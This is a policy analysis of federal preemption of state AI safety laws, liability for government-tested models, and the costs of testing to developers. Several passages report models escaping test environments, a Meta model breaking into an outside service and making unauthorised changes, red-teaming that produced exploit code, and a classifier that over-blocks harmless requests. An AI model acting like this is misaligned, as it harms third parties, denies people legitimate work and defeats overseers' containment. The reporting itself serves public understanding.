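Federal law can displace state law (preemption), but a test result or an agreement between a company and the Commerce Department can't. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the California and New York laws could be among them. Companies still have to obey those laws until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

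Companies' complaints about differing state rules have some basis. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as a marked departure from California's 15 days. But the added burden is modest, because a large developer can meet both deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The greater worry is that dozens of states could each write their own definitions, audit requirements and testing rules.

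Congress has struggled to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) gives its length as 269 pages. The draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

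Even this narrower clause would have left room for legal disputes. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws mix rules on developing AI with rules on using it. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but the outcome is harder to predict for a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests the underlying model. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

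On 23 July the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a shorter bill that Congress had not passed by early December. Capitol Releases reports that they narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments, and that the consumer group Public Knowledge now supports the bill. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. But the narrower clause has no expiry date, so states would lose those powers until Congress acted again.

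The word "new" is ambiguous. It could cover only duties that states create after the federal law takes effect, or any duty that goes beyond the federal ones. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, which suggests the sponsors want to displace existing laws. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says it would take precedence over "new state laws". Courts usually give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, so companies could spend years in court before they know which state laws no longer apply to them.

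The bill would replace those state duties with federal ones. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and pay for a yearly audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed private organisation to assess them at least every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Nothing in the bill would let a company substitute a voluntary government test for the audit or the assessment.

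The assessors would apply one national standard, but it might not be clear. They would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. For example, two assessors might disagree about the chance that a model will cause a $1 trillion disaster. One who puts it at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected loss of $100 million, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 would calculate $10 billion. If the model's expected benefits are worth $1 billion, the first assessor would accept it and the second would not, although both followed the same rule correctly.

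The bill would give developers more certainty about emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give reasons and, if the developer asked, defend the decision at a hearing. A provisional order would expire after at most 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it with new findings. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. An administration might still try to restrict a model through export controls by giving a different reason.

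Supporters make two main arguments for a national rule. The first is that it would give developers clear, uniform requirements. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and Representative Scott Peters contrasted the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork". The second is that it would protect Americans everywhere, including in states that have no frontier AI law. The second argument equally supports preemption and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

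The case against preemption is largely that no one knows much yet about regulating these models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California's experiment can produce evidence for good federal policy. If Congress ends the state laws before they have run for a year or two, it loses much of that evidence. Congress also legislates slowly. A state that finds a gap in its incident reports can close it within months, while a permanent federal rule might stay out of date much longer.

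The Senate has been considering a tougher version of the bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would give developers a federal duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block some unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts on testing.

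### Trading tests for protection

OpenAI proposed a more direct exchange in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Companies that shared their models and knowledge with the federal government would get relief from state AI legislation. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year. It also wanted one "front door" to the federal government, perhaps a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and liability protections for the companies taking part. Three months later the renamed institute took on that role, but OpenAI got neither liability protection nor relief from state law.

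Neither House proposal would make this trade. The June draft included a voluntary federal testing programme, but its preemption clause would have helped developers whether or not they joined. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability claims. It would give immunity from lawsuits only to the licensed assessors. A lawsuit against an assessor over a death or serious injury in a disaster would require clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

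One reason to protect the assessors first is that an organisation that earns a fee for reviewing a developer could not pay for a disaster costing billions, and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Without immunity, perhaps few competent organisations would want the job. But immunity weakens their incentive to be careful, which makes the government's power to revoke their licences more important. The developer could still be sued, and the bill would require it and its assessor to keep each unredacted report for at least five years. The bill exempts assessment material held by officials from freedom of information requests, but that exemption doesn't block a subpoena in a lawsuit.

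Legal protection for developers would have some public benefits. It could attract a company that now refuses to be tested, and it would make a frank report less risky for a developer to receive. A developer less worried about discovery in lawsuits might let testers see more and put more in writing. Congress set up a similar exchange in the 2002 SAFETY Act. The Department of Homeland Security reviews anti-terrorism products, and sellers of approved products face limited liability for claims arising from terrorist attacks. The sellers must carry insurance, so victims can still recover something.

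The objections are stronger when the test is weak. Lawsuits compensate victims and give developers a reason to look for dangers that officials missed. Immunity after a few days of testing would remove both benefits in exchange for little new information. It would also give companies a strong motive to lobby for easy tests. A safe harbour gives legal clarity only if companies know how to qualify for it, so the threshold can't be classified.

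Some Democrats instead want to increase developers' liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Any proposal to give developers immunity in exchange for testing would have to overcome opposition from legislators who think developers already have too little liability.

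### What the law on medical devices suggests

American courts have had to decide how much government review should protect a manufacturer. A 1976 statute prevents states from setting safety requirements for a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court has treated a successful injury claim as a state requirement, because it effectively requires the manufacturer to make the product differently. Whether the statute bars a claim therefore depends on what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required of that particular device.

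In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), a woman sued Medtronic over a pacemaker that had failed. The FDA had cleared it for sale through a light procedure called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court allowed her claims to go ahead because the FDA had compared the pacemaker with an older product and had not set safety requirements for its design.

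Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a catheter that burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The device had gone through premarket approval, in which the FDA examines detailed evidence of safety and effectiveness and may refuse permission. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 on each 510(k) clearance. It ruled eight to one that the statute barred the patient's claims about the catheter's design and labelling. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer breaks the FDA's requirements.

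A short AI test looks much more like the 20-hour clearance than the FDA's approval, mainly because a voluntary test imposes no requirements and the developer can alter the model the next day. The FDA's approval required the manufacturer to make the catheter as approved and to get permission for any change that affected safety. The number of hours matters less, since ten testers working 40-hour weeks would put 1,200 hours into a model in three weeks, within the 30 days allowed by the executive order.

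Even a thorough government review does not protect a company from lawsuits unless a statute bars the claims. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), a musician had lost part of an arm after being injected with a drug whose label the FDA had approved. The Supreme Court let the claim stand because the law on prescription drugs has no clause barring such claims, as the law on medical devices does, and because the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. Even a year-long government test of an AI model would probably leave the developer open to lawsuits unless Congress wrote such a clause.

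The device cases also show what Congress would be giving up, since a patient injured by a device that the FDA misjudged may get nothing from the manufacturer. The Court's majority in Riegel reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the many others whom the device helped, so an expert agency is better placed to weigh risks against benefits. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, did not believe that Congress had meant to leave patients without compensation. The victims of an AI model that a government had tested and misjudged could also get nothing from its developer, and there is much less experience of testing models than catheters.

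If Congress wanted to reward testing, it could match the legal protection to the strength of the review. Full immunity from design claims would need something close to premarket approval, in which an agency could refuse to allow a model's release and control later changes to it. A short voluntary test could earn less, such as a presumption that the developer took reasonable care over the dangers the testers examined. A victim could overturn the presumption by showing that the developer had withheld information or failed to fix a reported fault. The presumption should cover only the version tested, since a model's abilities can change considerably between testing and release.

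## What testing costs companies and which companies gain

A company that lets a government test its model may lose staff time, launch late, reveal some of its secrets to outsiders, and see a bad result reach the press. Officials who have seen what the model can do may also start making demands. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced government demands in the summer of 2026, but at most one of those demands resulted from a voluntary test.

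### Staff time, secrets and publicity

Axios reported that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions while the US centre tested GPT-5.6 in early July. Anthropic promised more in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026): staff to work alongside government testers, new teams for research the government wants, and a "significant compute allocation". The people who know a new model best are usually the ones trying to finish it, so losing them for a week before launch sets back that work as well as costing the company their wages.

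Computing is cheap by comparison. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. That would cost more than $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The attacks were part of OpenAI's own programme, not a government test.

The risk to trade secrets is harder to measure. Executive Order 14409 provides for protecting developers' intellectual property but left the terms for later negotiation, and Ropes & Gray advises companies to read them closely before agreeing. Developers may worry as much about the partners who get a model early as about the officials who do. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that by early June about 200 firms had access to Anthropic's Mythos through Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for cyber defence.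 They included Google and Microsoft, which make competing models. Anthropic chose to invite these firms, so it evidently thought the exposure was worth it.

A company can get bad publicity from an unflattering finding, like the UK institute's on GPT-6 Astra, or from an accident during the test. In early August Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, Nolan reported. The private tester Irregular had misconfigured the test and left the model connected to the internet. The model then found a flaw in an outside service and made unauthorised changes there, which Meta had to explain.

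### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

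Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose.

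The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon reportedly shared the report with the administration, and the White House became worried about China's access to the model, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm.

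A private company working outside the government's testing programme therefore produced the finding that took the models off the market. Anthropic had taken part in government tests and still faced the order, which it could not have avoided by refusing them.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because every other model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument, but anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison. Officials also had a reasonable worry that a trick that gets past the safeguards for a harmless task might be a first step towards one that works for dangerous tasks. They never published their reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether they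 had evidence of this.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background, and people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had helped to reduce friction.

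On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos. The administration lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers could use it again the next day.

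Testing played a larger part in ending the dispute than in starting it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also said that researchers from the US centre had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. This fits Transformer's conclusion that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision to impose the controls, but the tests may have given officials a technical reason to lift them.

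Customers paid for part of the settlement, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. In late June the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked the company to limit the first release to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

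OpenAI agreed, but Altman told employees in a memo that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. The company had thought it might need to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

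OpenAI's voluntary openness probably contributed to the demand. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and they knew about that capability at least partly from OpenAI's previews. But they would have learned of it at launch anyway, and might then have treated OpenAI as they had treated Anthropic.

Officials were apparently reacting to how capable GPT-5.6 was and wanted more time to check its safeguards. The request does not seem to have followed a failed test. OpenAI's own evaluations put the model below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. It had found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, but it had not built a complete working attack without human help.

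The US centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that choices about when and how widely to launch a model "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was legally right about OpenAI, since the executive order rules out mandatory licensing and nobody had issued an order against GPT-5.6. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced its rival Anthropic to switch off its best models. Lutnick had also used different language in public, writing that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to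 limit its next model release* points out that companies were unsure which part of the government was in charge, because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

OpenAI fared better than Anthropic. It waited 13 days for a full launch, while Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using. Cooperation may not explain the difference, since Anthropic had also cooperated with government testers. Anthropic had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon, which may have mattered more than anything it did about testing. Developers might still conclude that cooperation leads to gentler treatment, and they seem to have believed this before the summer. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that sources at leading companies said they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian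 steps".

### Government approval of the first customers

OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers for GPT-5.6, and officials gave feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). In a memo, Altman described this as approval "customer by customer".

CNBC reported in July on government approval of partner lists, which would extend this arrangement beyond a single launch. According to Quartz (2026), the approvals would cover Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, and would run through Gold Eagle, the new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", The Next Web reported. The official was addressing a slightly different point, because a government can let the company choose the release date and still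 decide who gets the model first.

It makes sense to give defenders a powerful hacking tool before everyone else, and officials may know which power companies or banks are most exposed. But DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for access to Mythos. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that a system with no published criteria and no appeal would let officials discriminate between companies. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the wider framework covered.

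Early access is worth money to the customer. A security firm with a month's head start on Mythos can find flaws and sell fixes that its competitors can't yet offer. Ropes & Gray warns that the order may create a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models first. A firm left off the list can do little about it and may never learn why officials excluded it. Foreign organisations had a further disadvantage in June, when the first group to regain Mythos was entirely American.

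### The price of a delay

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and a new model would add 10 per cent, or $5 billion. If a government review holds the launch back by 30 days, the developer forgoes

$5 billion × 30/365 ≈ $0.41 billion.

That is nearly 300 times the $1.4 million estimated above for OpenAI's automated attacks. Delay is therefore probably the largest cost of an ordinary test, unless the review adds little to the time the company would have taken anyway. The government asks for models that are nearly ready, so its tests can overlap with the developer's final checks. When OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6, it planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers, about as long as the restriction lasted.

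The cost of a delay depends even more on whether rivals also have to wait. Much of a new model's extra revenue may come from customers who switch from another developer. If every developer has to wait, those customers don't switch during the delay, and each company loses only revenue that would have been new to the industry. If one company waits alone, a competitor may launch first, win some of that company's customers and keep them for much longer than a month. The table shows how much this changes the result in different versions of the example.

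| Invented case | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|
| The launch slips by 30 days | $0.41 billion |
| The review overlaps with 20 days of the developer's own checks | $0.14 billion |
| Rivals wait too, and $3 billion of the $5 billion would have come from them | $0.16 billion |
| A rival launches first and takes customers worth 1% of revenue for a year | $0.91 billion |

All these figures are for revenue. The loss of profit is smaller, because the developer saves the cost of running the model for a month and can use the idle chips for other customers or for research. If the next model will replace this one on a fixed date, a month's delay removes the last month of sales, when they are highest, so the loss is larger than a slow first month of sales would suggest.

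Developers sometimes accept longer delays without a government asking. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back its latest model for six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and that it might wait longer (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In the invented example, six weeks would cost about $0.58 billion. Amodei called such delays costly, but Anthropic evidently thought releasing the model too early could cost more.

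Uncertainty may cost companies more than delay. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a 1 per cent fall would be a loss of nearly $10 billion, more than 20 times the cost of the 30-day delay. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. After the June order, the forecaster FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its share sale by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. It did so mainly because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice.

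That forecast was made during the dispute, and the order lasted less than three weeks, so the effect has probably faded. But the forecast suggests that a fixed 30-day review would worry investors less than a power that officials rarely use and never explain. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but found it hard to build "when there's a moving target".

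### Whether testing protects the largest developers

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Government testing could have this effect because much of its cost is fixed. If each test costs a developer $2 million in staff, security and lawyers, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $50 million, but only 0.004 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Large developers also have people in Washington who can explain an odd result to the right official. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended when the White House presented its framework in August, although Forlini reported that some smaller ones were there.

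Most small developers would never face this cost, because the framework is meant for state-of-the-art models, which they don't make. A small company would face it just as it caught up with the leaders, when its entry would help competition most. By then it would probably have raised a lot of money, since frontier models are expensive to train. The fixed cost of a test alone is unlikely to stop it, but a long negotiation with several agencies might.

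In the summer of 2026 the restrictions hurt the leading companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI had to hold back their best models while every other developer kept selling. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that developers had been constantly overtaking one another and that this pressure drove progress. Delaying the leader gives its competitors more time to catch up. AISI found in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so a 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

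If researchers keep working on the next model while the government tests the current one, each launch comes a month late but the pace of development stays the same, so the lead does not shrink by another month with every release. Nolan, however, read the reported limit on "employees" to mean that the developer's own staff could not use the model during the review. In that case the losses would add up, because companies increasingly use their newest models to build the next ones and would lose a month of that help each time.

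The framework appears to leave out publishers of open models, so they face no review or delay. Nolan reports that some of them would still rather be included, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved. A bank's purchasing department could easily treat an untested model as risky, even though the government never offered to test it. Some companies that work with open models didn't know whether they could submit one.

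Foreign developers have a similar problem, and giving an unreleased model to the NSA could also raise security concerns in their home countries, according to Ropes & Gray. A French or South Korean company might have to choose between keeping its own government's trust and keeping an American customer's. But foreign developers also gained a selling point in June, when Washington cut off Anthropic's customers around the world with a single letter. European companies that rely on AI now have more reason to keep a supplier outside the United States, at least as a backup.

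Chinese developers seem to benefit most clearly from a delay that binds only American companies. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, made this argument when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, warning that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". Some of the evidence for his argument is weaker than it first looked. In June, Axios cited two evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity, but a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 a month later found it clearly behind. Chinese models had also become more popular on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models, but Axios linked this to customers' efforts to cut costs.

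Government testing can also help small developers, because it gives them expert attention they could not afford. A start-up probably gains more from this than OpenAI, which can hire its own hackers and whose name customers already know. But the agencies spend their limited time on the most capable models, which mostly come from large companies. A small developer can download the UK institute's free testing software, but it still needs skilled people to run the tests and interpret the results. Governments could make testing fairer by reserving some of their testers' time for companies below a certain size. That would cost money, and the US centre in particular has little to spare.

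### The shared cost of an accident

When one company has a serious accident, its competitors often suffer too. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight of its own reactors within months, although their owners had nothing to do with the accident. American nuclear companies had learned this from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they set up a joint body that year to inspect one another's plants.

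AI companies may have had a mild version of this experience in 2026. Over the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of test environments, and some broke into real systems. Johnson writes that a broad voter backlash against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence then helped shape November's midterm elections. The Democratic leader in the House had said in September that a Democratic majority would make regulating AI a top priority. Voters had several complaints, so nobody can say how much the accidents contributed to the backlash. Any new laws, however, would apply to all developers, including the careful ones.

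An extension of the invented example shows why companies might want everyone to take part in testing. Suppose there are four developers, each with revenue of $50 billion, and that a disaster involving any one of their models would cut the revenue of all four by a fifth for a year. Each would lose $10 billion, and the industry $40 billion. If one developer waits 30 days for a test and the others don't, it forgoes at least $0.41 billion. To pay for itself, the test has to reduce the chance of a disaster by

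0.41 / 10 ≈ 4.1 percentage points.

For the industry as a whole, a reduction of about one percentage point would be enough to justify that company's loss. But the company bears the whole loss and gets only a quarter of the benefit, so it may decide not to wait.

If all four companies wait, each forgoes only $0.16 billion, because none loses customers to the others. Each also benefits from the tests of the other three. To justify the wait, the four tests together have to reduce the chance of a disaster by 1.6 percentage points. That is 0.4 points per model, a tenth of what the company acting alone needed. The numbers are invented, and a real disaster could cost far more, mostly to people outside the industry. But the comparison holds more generally, because a shared rule lowers each company's cost and increases its benefit.

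The calculation assumes that tests make a disaster less likely. Fixing the flaws that testers report should reduce the risk, but several of the summer's accidents happened during tests, including those involving Hugging Face, Meta's model and the UK institute. If a badly contained test adds half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, it more than cancels the 0.4-point reduction that each test needs to achieve. Companies therefore have a financial interest in how well government laboratories secure their networks.

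In November, Amodei suggested that Congress could give the US centre the power to decide when developers must pause training. He also hoped that Anthropic's own delay would encourage other companies to call for a wider halt. A binding pause would make the whole industry safer if the centre used this power well. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want one, because it would spare the company from waiting while its competitors kept selling.
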